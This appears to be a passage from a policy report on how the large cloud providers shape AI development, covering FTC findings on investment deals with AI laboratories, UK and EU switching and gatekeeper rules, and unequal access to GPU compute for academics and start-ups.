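In January 2023, van der Vlist and colleagues used a program to collect the product pages of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and sorted 852 offerings into categories by hand. They linked two products whenever the documentation of one mentioned the other, and counted references to AI. Google mentioned AI or machine learning in the documentation of 49% of its products, Microsoft in 37% and Amazon in 9%. The AI services had many links to storage, databases and management tools, and at Microsoft and Google they were at the centre of the network. Van der Vlist and colleagues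 conclude that AI has become part of the general cloud, and that developers who adopt it become dependent on the rest of that cloud.

The study's account of how the products connect is convincing because, as van der Vlist and colleagues argue, technical documentation has to be fairly accurate for developers' programs to work. But the counts partly depend on how companies word their product pages. A page can describe speech recognition without using the term "AI", so the 9% for Amazon does not mean that it had a fifth as much AI as Google. A link between two products may also represent a useful option that customers can ignore.

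Neither study can establish how many developers wanted to leave and failed. Researchers would need usage records, interviews or prices before and after a change of provider to find out. Public documents also leave out the terms that large customers negotiate. Luitse acknowledges this and notes that the actual means of control are likely to be in contracts. The FTC had the legal power to demand those contracts.

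### Investment that comes back as cloud spending

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it do so without accusing a company of anything. A year later, FTC staff reported on the three partnerships between these companies. In each one, a cloud company had invested in an AI laboratory that had promised to spend large sums on the investor's cloud.

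| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Cloud spending promised by the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" of dollars |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Amazon's September 2023 agreement with Anthropic is an example of what FTC staff call "circular spending". Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Suppose AWS spends 60 cents (an invented figure) to provide a dollar's worth of service. Once both companies have spent the full amount, Amazon has its $4 billion back as revenue, has paid $2.4 billion to supply the service, and still owns its stake in Anthropic. In effect, it has bought the stake for $2.4 billion, mostly in computing power. The $4 billion also counts as ordinary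 demand in market-share statistics based on revenue.

FTC staff found documents in which several of the cloud companies treated their investments and cloud contracts as linked, even if separate teams negotiated the two, as one company said publicly of its own deals. One provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. Another passage, also anonymous, said that if the laboratory ran out of money, the provider could rent the hardware to someone else or use it internally.

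These agreements may also have an innocent explanation. A laboratory that needs billions of dollars of computing would have spent most of the money on a cloud anyway, and suppliers in many industries finance their customers. But these agreements stand out for the number of other conditions attached. One laboratory could not release a model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Laboratories received discounts that were sometimes much larger than advertised ones, although FTC staff could not compare them with other private deals. In return, some of the cloud companies gained access to models, training methods and sales figures. One cloud company valued its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need.

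The report's staff covered only three partnerships and did not assess whether they harmed competition. They also removed names and many figures to protect business secrets. Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

The arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI has changed the most since then. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In October 2025 it received a 27% stake in OpenAI's new for-profit company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud work (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft announced in April 2026 that OpenAI could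 offer all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer exclusively.

The $250 billion is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by January 2025, so it cannot be Microsoft's own money coming back. OpenAI has to earn it or raise it from others. One of them, Amazon, pledged up to $50 billion in February 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. AWS became the exclusive cloud for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents. OpenAI also enlarged its $38 billion contract with AWS, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Part of Amazon's investment will therefore probably come back to it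 in the same way.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic has grown along its original lines. In November 2024, Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner and said it would train future models on Amazon's chips. According to heise, Amazon promised a further $25 billion in 2026, and Anthropic will book more of Amazon's cloud resources in return. Anthropic works this closely with AWS even though it also has a partnership with Google. The table's figures for Google and Anthropic date from January 2025, when Google's investment was already the smallest of the three.

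### Is a large provider simply the better choice?

The providers say customers stay because renting from a large company is a good deal. AWS argues that paying by the hour turns a large fixed cost into a much smaller variable one. The Swallow project's figures support this. The team's 256 accelerators would have cost roughly $9 million to buy at about $35,000 per chip, the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus. The team used them for about 100,000 chip-hours, so for this one project renting was cheaper at any price below $90 per chip-hour. Cloud companies charge a small fraction of that because they can rent the same machines to the next customer.

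The advantage shrinks for a developer that uses its chips all the time. Spread over three years of constant use, $35,000 is only $1.33 an hour, before electricity, buildings and staff. This helps explain why xAI bought its own chips, while start-ups hardly ever do. The FTC cites a survey by Engine, an organisation that represents start-ups, in which none of the companies ran its own hosting infrastructure.

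Scale should also improve security, since a large provider can spread the cost of guards, specialists and encryption across millions of customers. AWS, for example, offers some ordinary servers that encrypt a customer's data in memory for 10% more than the usual price. A small team would struggle to set up anything comparable. But offering security products does not prove that a cloud suffers fewer breaches, and when customers share infrastructure, one failure can affect many of them at once. An AWS outage in June 2023 disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit, as van der Vlist and colleagues note.

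The efficiency argument is strong for small teams and occasional projects. It explains less well why customers stay with the same large provider, because a competitor of similar size could offer the same savings. Customers also may not receive all the savings. The high returns that the CMA found at AWS and Microsoft are hard to reconcile with intense competition for customers who can easily leave.

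### Laboratories that use several clouds

OpenAI now buys computing from Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic uses both AWS and Google, its two main partners, even though they design different chips with different software. Technical lock-in is evidently not decisive for a laboratory with enough engineers to work across providers.

The FTC does give one example of a slow move. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to transfer its services to Azure, and a change to its public code in December 2020, labelled "move to azure", suggests the work was still under way 17 months later. This is thin evidence, because the change was to the code of GPT-2, by then an old model that OpenAI may have left until last.

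OpenAI seems to have stayed with Microsoft more because of its contracts than because its code was hard to move. Press reports in October 2024 described OpenAI's leaders as frustrated that Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough, yet OpenAI signed large agreements with other cloud providers only as Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. Once the terms changed, OpenAI was able to add AWS within months.

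Smaller developers have less bargaining power than OpenAI, which could renegotiate because Microsoft wanted to keep it and Amazon was willing to invest billions to attract it. A company that spends $1 million a year on AWS can reasonably expect a discount of about 6%, according to an industry guide that the FTC cites, and a cloud provider is unlikely to pay for that company to rewrite all its software for a second type of chip. OpenAI now has large contracts with AWS and with Oracle and CoreWeave, which are outside the three largest clouds. Small developers benefit from this only if those companies have capacity left to rent to them.

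## Have competition rules made it easier to switch?

OpenAI could renegotiate an exclusive contract, but smaller customers depend on the rights that the law or a provider's standard terms give them. Regulators in the UK and the EU have tried to widen those rights, and it now costs less to move data between clouds. There is little evidence yet that more customers are moving. The regulators were also thinking more about ordinary business computing than about AI development.

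### The UK accepted promises instead of giving orders

The CMA finished its cloud inquiry on 31 July 2025. It traced part of AWS's and Microsoft's market power to egress fees and the technical difficulty of combining clouds. It also objected to how Microsoft licenses its business software. Microsoft charged AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some programs than it charged its own Azure customers, so companies that relied on those programs had a reason to choose Azure.

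According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records that the group instead recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. A 2024 law allows the CMA to set binding rules of conduct for a company with this status, but only after a formal investigation.

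The CMA's board replied eight months later, on 31 March 2026. It accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft on egress fees and interoperability (how well their clouds work with others). It also announced an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, which began in May. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) gives speed as the main reason for this approach. The companies could start changing their terms at once, while the software investigation could deal with licensing, where the board had seen no material progress. That investigation would also cover the AI assistants Microsoft is adding to its office programs. The board kept the option of a formal cloud investigation and conceded that the effect of the commitments on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

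Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) also reports concern about the CMA's independence, because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon. Gurr did not take part in this decision.

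### What did AWS and Microsoft promise?

The table sets out the main commitments of March 2026, along with some steps the companies had already taken.

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who switch | 180 days to finish, up from 90 | 180 days to finish, up from 60 |
| Who gets the longer period | UK customers who switch at least one service | UK customers who leave Azure or a single Azure service, for services in UK data centres |
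| Transfers for customers who use several clouds | At cost | At cost, now also over Microsoft's faster premium network from UK data centres |
| Legal form | A contract addendum that applies automatically | Amended contracts within two months |
| Direct links between data centres | Google first, Microsoft in summer 2026, with a free tier | AWS by summer 2026, Google in early 2027 |
| Requests for better interoperability | Existing channels | A new channel for competitors within six months |
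| Tools for managing several clouds | Further work on one interface within three to six months | Azure Arc, already extended to cover Google Cloud |

Both companies also agreed to tell the CMA how many customers use the new terms and products, and to bring relevant EU cloud standards to British customers.

The free transfer saves customers less than it seems to, because AWS was already waiving the fee for eligible customers who left. The developer in the earlier example, with a petabyte in S3, benefits more from the longer deadline. Its four engineers needed six months to rewrite its software, so they could just about finish within 180 days but not within 90.

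The geographical limit on Microsoft's terms could matter to AI developers, who often rent accelerators wherever they are available. A British company that stores its training data in an American Azure region does not get the longer period under these commitments.

Developers who keep their data in one cloud and rent accelerators in another should gain more from the promise of transfers at cost. At AWS's list prices, reading the petabyte from outside once a month costs up to $648,000 a year. The commitments give no figure for "cost", so the saving is hard to calculate and customers would struggle to check their bills. AWS's private link, Interconnect, is easier to assess because Amazon (2026) promises a flat price with no charge for the data transferred. Reading the petabyte once a month would use less than a third of a 10-gigabit-per-second link's capacity.

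Putting the fee terms into contracts, which customers can enforce, partly answers Hansford's objection. The promise that a management tool will be ready in six months was made to the CMA, so customers cannot enforce it. If the tool is late, the CMA's main sanction is to open the formal investigation it put off.

### What had changed by the autumn?

AWS and Microsoft have delivered much of what they promised. By October 2026, AWS offered private links to Google and Oracle and had a link to Azure in public preview. Microsoft introduced its side of the Azure connection in September as a private link that it manages for the customer (Woollacott, 2026, *Multi-cloud with AWS and Azure just got a whole lot easier*).

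On 16 October the CMA confirmed that both companies had removed transfer fees for customers who switch and reduced them for customers who use several clouds. It also credited them with new AI tools that automate some of the technical work of moving. These tools could eventually matter more than the fee changes, because rewriting software costs more than the fees. In March, however, the CMA had said the companies' migration agents were for moving from a customer's own servers into the cloud, and it expected them to help with switching only later.

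The CMA still wants customers to manage logins and permissions across clouds more easily, and to move portable systems without unnecessary obstacles. On 19 November it began asking developers about identity and access management (IAM) and Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026), with answers due on 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). For a team like Swallow's, these questions are closer to the real obstacle than egress fees are. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

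On the same day in October, the CMA proposed SMS for Microsoft in business software. Its reasons included the barriers customers face when switching and Microsoft's advantage in connecting its own products. A final decision is due by February 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that Microsoft disagreed and said its products were open and interoperable. Microsoft also welcomed what it described as a finding that its position in cloud did not call for designation, although the CMA has kept a full cloud investigation under review.

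Binding rules on Microsoft's licences could save money for companies that run Windows servers or Microsoft databases in other clouds. They would do less for developers who train models, because training clusters generally run on Linux, which is free.

### The EU's Data Act gives customers a right to leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers a legal right to switch cloud providers. It covers any cloud provider with customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Kirkwood points out that several of the British commitments repeat what this law already requires.

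Under the Act, a provider may not demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider must then normally help the customer move within 30 days, while keeping the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can extend the period to as much as seven months, but it has to explain why. The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as the customer thinks it needs. Afterwards the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

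The technical duties depend on the kind of service. An IaaS provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning that features shared by the old and new services produce materially comparable results. PaaS and SaaS providers must offer open interfaces free of charge and follow common European standards once these exist. No provider has to develop new technology or disclose trade secrets. A developer leaving SageMaker can therefore demand its data in a usable format, but AWS does not have to make SageMaker's training commands work on Azure.

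Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers for switching, but no more than the switch costs the provider. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all. They may still charge customers who use two clouds in parallel for transfers, up to cost. For customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google, the change will mostly turn an existing waiver into a legal right. It may matter more to customers of providers that still charge.

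The ban has some gaps that matter for AI. The Act's definition of a switching charge excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a developer with a three-year GPU contract may be able to move its data for free after one year but still owe a large penalty. The ban also does not apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer and does not sell widely. This exception might cover a cluster built for a single AI lab, though such a lab can usually negotiate its own terms.

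### How can a cloud become a gatekeeper without passing the size tests?

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's competition law for large online platforms that connect businesses with their customers. It imposes extra duties on companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers" for particular services. On 18 November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft for their cloud services, AWS and Azure (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services.

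The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain numerical tests, including more than 45 million monthly end users and more than 10,000 business users a year in the EU, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*. AWS and Azure do not meet the tests. A likely reason is that user counts suit consumer services better than cloud services. Millions of people may use a bank's website without being customers of the cloud it runs on.

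The numbers are only a shortcut for a three-part test: the company must have a significant impact on the EU market, its service must be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and its position must be entrenched and durable. The Commission can still designate a service that falls short of the numbers after a market investigation, but it has to prove all three parts itself. It did this in 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet software.

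On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it considered the three-part test met. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes AWS and Azure as the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, and each as an important gateway. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* lists the other grounds, including high switching costs and far more capacity and investment than competitors. The Commission also said that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the resulting demand to themselves. This is one of the few points where either inquiry deals directly with AI.

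AWS replied that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that a second layer of rules would harm European competitiveness, according to Euronext. The two laws overlap on moving data, but the Data Act does little about bundling, which Kirkwood considers its main gap. Microsoft complained that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini, Google's AI model. Microsoft's complaint has some support in worldwide market shares. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites Synergy estimates that AWS had 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, Azure 19% and Google 16%. But the Commission is judging the European market, where AWS has about 30% and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. The CMA put Google at only 5–10% of IaaS in the UK and EEA in 2024.

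The final decision was still pending in early December 2026. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quoted two unnamed people who expected the Commission to designate both services within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*).

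Some of the DMA's existing duties would fit cloud services well. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them or attach disproportionate conditions to ending a contract, and it must give those customers free access to the data they generate on its service. Other duties fit badly, because the ban on self-preferencing mainly concerns rankings, such as search results, and the interoperability rules mostly concern operating systems, voice assistants and messaging. The Commission therefore opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the DMA can deal effectively with cloud services. CNA's sources said that AWS and Azure would also face new conditions, which could matter more to developers than the designation itself, but gave no details.

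### Are egress fees the wrong target?

In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that regulators are wrong to focus on data transfer fees. Both work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the one-off cost of transferring data below 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Large customers can negotiate the fee or compress their data, but all of them have to reconfigure their systems, and many pay for two clouds and two sets of software licences during the move.

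The petabyte example supports them, since a complete waiver would cut the combined cost of transfer and rewriting by only about a tenth.

Hogg and Bulla also say the waivers suit few customers, because the waivers require a quick and complete exit, while companies move slowly and usually move only part of what they have. This criticism is fair for the programmes AWS, Microsoft and Google introduced in 2024, but less so for the British terms, which allow 180 days and cover a single service. Their argument is also weaker for customers who use two clouds at once and pay the fee repeatedly.

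Hogg and Bulla would rather have lawmakers address bundling. Each hyperscaler runs a marketplace for other companies' software and gives larger discounts to customers who buy more through it. A customer that moves its computing elsewhere may then lose a discount on unrelated software. Hogg and Bulla fear that AI models will become part of such bundles, through discounts or early access for customers of one cloud. They don't estimate how many customers stay because of bundling. The best evidence for their case is the CMA's finding on Microsoft's licences, which concerns older products.

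The US has taken less formal action. Under the previous administration, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into Microsoft's licensing, including the ties between its office software and its cloud. Hogg and Bulla say that pressure from the FTC and the approaching EU rules led the three hyperscalers to introduce their waivers in 2024. American customers may therefore already have benefited from the EU rules.

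Data on switching would help settle the argument. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, but that finding predates the 2026 commitments. Its October announcement describes what the companies have built, but not how many customers have moved. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to share uptake figures with the CMA, which would help, although some customers might use a waiver for a move they would have made anyway.

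Market shares are a poor substitute for data on switching. AWS's worldwide share fell from 28% to 26% between the first and third quarters of 2026, but its third-quarter revenue was 39% higher than a year earlier. It lost share because the whole market grew faster, by 55%. That could happen without any customers leaving AWS, if new customers and projects went elsewhere.

### Would easier switching give developers more accelerators?

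Rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers do not increase the supply of chips. If AWS, Microsoft and Google have each rented out all their accelerators, a start-up can move its data out of AWS for free and still find nothing to rent at the other two. The rules limit what the old provider can do to keep a customer, but they do not require another provider to accept that customer. Free data transfer would not have helped the start-ups that could not get GPUs in 2023.

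When providers have spare chips, easier switching could lower prices, because providers have more reason to offer a good deal to customers who can leave. A small developer might then be able to afford a longer training run. But cloud revenue has grown by more than half in a year, and AI services make up about a third of it, so providers probably feel little pressure to lower prices at present.

Developers are more likely to gain if they can combine a hyperscaler's storage with a smaller provider's accelerators. Synergy counts CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing smaller clouds, and Hogg and Bulla note that Meta and SpaceX have also begun to sell computing capacity. Cheaper transfers out of S3 would make these companies more useful to developers who already store their data there. But the partners AWS names for its private links are Google,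 Oracle and Microsoft, which are all among the five largest owners of AI compute. AWS has said it is open to adding others.

None of the British commitments deals with code written for one company's chips, such as Amazon's Trainium. Hyperscalers have generally kept their own chips for their own clouds, but Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV. If those operators rent the systems out, developers with code written for TPUs will have somewhere else to run it, which may help them more than the switching rules do.

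## Who gets enough compute to develop AI?

A developer that is free to change provider still has to find and pay for chips, and the number it needs depends on what it wants to do. The table gives examples at four levels of access, using a price of $2.95 per hour for an H100, which EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported on 28 November.

| Level of access | Example | Chips | Approximate cost |
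|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a finished model | 20 million tokens through an API, at $5 per million | None | $100 |
| Adapting an open-weight model | A fine-tuning job of three days | 8 | $1,700 |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Swallow's additional training, 16 days | 256 | $295,000 |
| Training a small model | Pythia-1B, with 1 billion parameters, 8 days | 4 | $2,300 |
| Training a small model | SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, 24 days | 384 | $650,000 |
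| Training at the frontier | 90 days on as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025 | 200,000 | $1.3 billion |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The API price is the average cost that SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, reports for its own use in early 2026 in *The Great GPU Shortage*. The fine-tuning job and the frontier run are invented examples, and the time for Pythia-1B, an open research model, is an estimate. The costs cover only the final run and exclude failed experiments, storage and salaries. Small customers may pay more than $2.95. In mid-October the median advertised price for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, against $2.74 in an index of transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

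Adapting a large model can cost more than training a small one, so the two middle levels overlap. The last level is far more expensive, with the frontier run costing about 2,000 times as much as training SmolLM3. Frontier laboratories use newer chips than the H100 and negotiate their own prices, so $1.3 billion is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### How the academic compute divide opened

The term "compute divide" goes back at least to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. It found that large technology companies and the 50 top-ranked universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning took off. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the widening gap between large companies and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power.

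*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured the compute gap between universities and companies using 650 notable models, defined as highly cited, historically important or the best of their time. Models counted as large if their training compute was in the top quarter for their time. University laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced 81% of them.

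Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field. Teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams, and about 30% of the teams with industry members had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

Money only partly explains the falling academic share. Companies also employ engineers who keep large clusters running, and several leading laboratories belong to cloud operators or have partnerships with them. Universities study a wider range of subjects, many of which don't require large models, so the falling share does not measure how many academics wanted to train a large model but could not.

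*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions about the compute available to them. The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. Two thirds rated their institution's cluster three out of five or lower, and 41% said it could not run a single job across several servers. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100 GPUs. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts.

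Price partly explains why so few academics rented cloud compute. A server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve on AWS for five years.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated what academics could train with such equipment. They timed a few training steps for each model, tried different ways of saving memory, and extrapolated from the best result to a full training run. Pythia-1B was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings, but only 18 with the best ones. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, would still take 170 days on the same four chips. A research group willing to wait could therefore train a small language model, but a single experiment with a medium-sized one would occupy its hardware for almost half a year.

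### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Recent studies suggest that researchers have much better chips but not many more of them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used one to eight throughout the period.

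*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the reported hardware from 13,921 language-processing conference papers, then added up the rated speeds of each paper's chips. The median total rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100 GPUs. Newer chips accounted for much of this increase. Even in 2025, only 12% of the papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

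That is almost a fourteenfold improvement in five years. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, which amounts to about a hundredfold increase over five years. The gap between the equipment behind an ordinary research paper and the largest cluster has therefore grown roughly sevenfold.

Published papers are an imperfect guide to the level of access to compute. Only 38.5% of the papers Chen and colleagues studied gave both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' survey answers and found that 46% had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Such under-reporting could overturn the trend only if it had changed a great deal since 2020.

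Companies also produce far more notable models than universities do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 from companies in 2025, one from universities alone and five from universities and companies together. These figures are not directly comparable with the 10% that Besiroglu and colleagues found, which covers only models with unusually large training compute.

Access to compute also varies widely between universities. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that 71% of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023 came from the most research-intensive American universities. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have their own cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten of the 87 German clusters serve only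 particular research groups, and most use ordinary processors, which are of limited use for training AI.

### How do providers ration chips in a shortage?

Start-ups can raise money more easily than universities, but in 2026 money did not always get them chips. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that providers had no GPUs of any type left to rent without a contract. When it looked for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s, half the providers it asked had none. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

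SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges some rentals, so it benefits from talk of a shortage. But data from another firm, Ornn, also show steep price rises. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rental prices rose 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s between January and October.

Cloud providers use more than price to decide who gets chips. They seldom change the posted price of short-term rentals, so when demand is high, a latecomer may find nothing available at any price. Customers who already hold this capacity have been reluctant to give it up, and some sublet what they don't need.

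Most capacity goes to customers with contracts. AI laboratories usually sign for four or five years and may take 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one deal. A provider would have to find dozens of smaller customers to earn as much. The laboratories have also been renewing contracts for their older H100s, which keeps those chips from reaching smaller buyers.

A start-up can get into this queue by committing for longer, but that is risky. Some smaller AI companies have accepted contracts of more than four years and paid over 20% in advance. Even a three-year contract for 64 H100s would cost about $5 million at $2.95 an hour, including $1 million up front if the provider asks for 20%. That would buy more than seven times the chip-hours used to train SmolLM3. A start-up that wanted to train only one such model would have to find a use for the remaining hours or sublet them.

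Cloud credits help start-ups pay for GPUs but don't shorten the wait for them. In *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026), Indian founders and investors describe waits of three to four months for GPUs, even though many start-ups have free cloud credits for their first year. If the credits expire on a fixed date, a start-up could lose some of their value while it waits. Similarly, a higher quota on AWS lets a customer request more machines but doesn't guarantee that any are available.

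Large companies also have to choose between outside customers and their own researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Outside customers cannot see such decisions, and they receive only the computing power left over from the company's own models.

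Small buyers have found some ways to get compute without queuing for it. Brokers such as San Francisco Compute search for unused clusters, and some venture-capital firms offer access to chips along with funding. Other start-ups have signed with providers that lack proper security. Arcee, which develops open models, lost compute it had been promised when its partner's data centre was late.

Buying chips is another option, but it has become more expensive. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one of Nvidia's workstation GPUs costs $16,000, up from about $8,565 when it went on sale in March 2025. Some start-ups that used to rent all their capacity and resell it are now buying chips anyway, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

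In 2026, a frontier laboratory could contract for 48,000 new GPUs at once, a start-up had trouble finding 64 older ones, and the research for a typical paper used about four.

### What do public computing programmes offer?

Governments have responded mainly by giving researchers and small companies computing time. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended prioritising work that companies have little reason to do, such as scrutinising large models, improving safety and building models for neglected diseases or less widely spoken languages. Most public programmes are open to a wider range of projects.

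The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR is largely a broker that connects researchers with federal supercomputers and with resources from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which GovExec (2026) names as partners. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), from the grant-advice site Granted, reports that NAIRR allocates resources monthly instead of through a grant competition.

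In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) (Bruch, 2026). The centre will coordinate and train users but will not buy hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. At $2.95 an hour per H100, the whole grant would rent only about 270 of them continuously for five years. NAIRR's capacity therefore depends on what agencies and companies contribute.

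The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU similar to an H100. Cambridge's first machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for AMD chips that would give Cambridge six times as much capacity, according to w.media's *UK Gov't to invest £36 million to increase Cambridge supercomputer's capacity* (2026).

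According to *Expression of Interest* (2026), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), researchers, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies can use the AIRR free of charge for projects that take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. One route, Rapid Access, is for small and medium-sized organisations. Startup Mag describes how assessors for another route, Innovator, sorted applications into three tiers and served the best first. They could then use a partial lottery among the middle tier until the GPU hours ran out. A lottery gives little-known applicants a better chance than a ranking by reputation would, but they cannot count on getting the hours.

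The EU has 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them. They offer free support to start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body. The EU also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors (european.cloud, 2026). Three of them would start with up to twice as many AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later grow to at least four times that factory's level, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.

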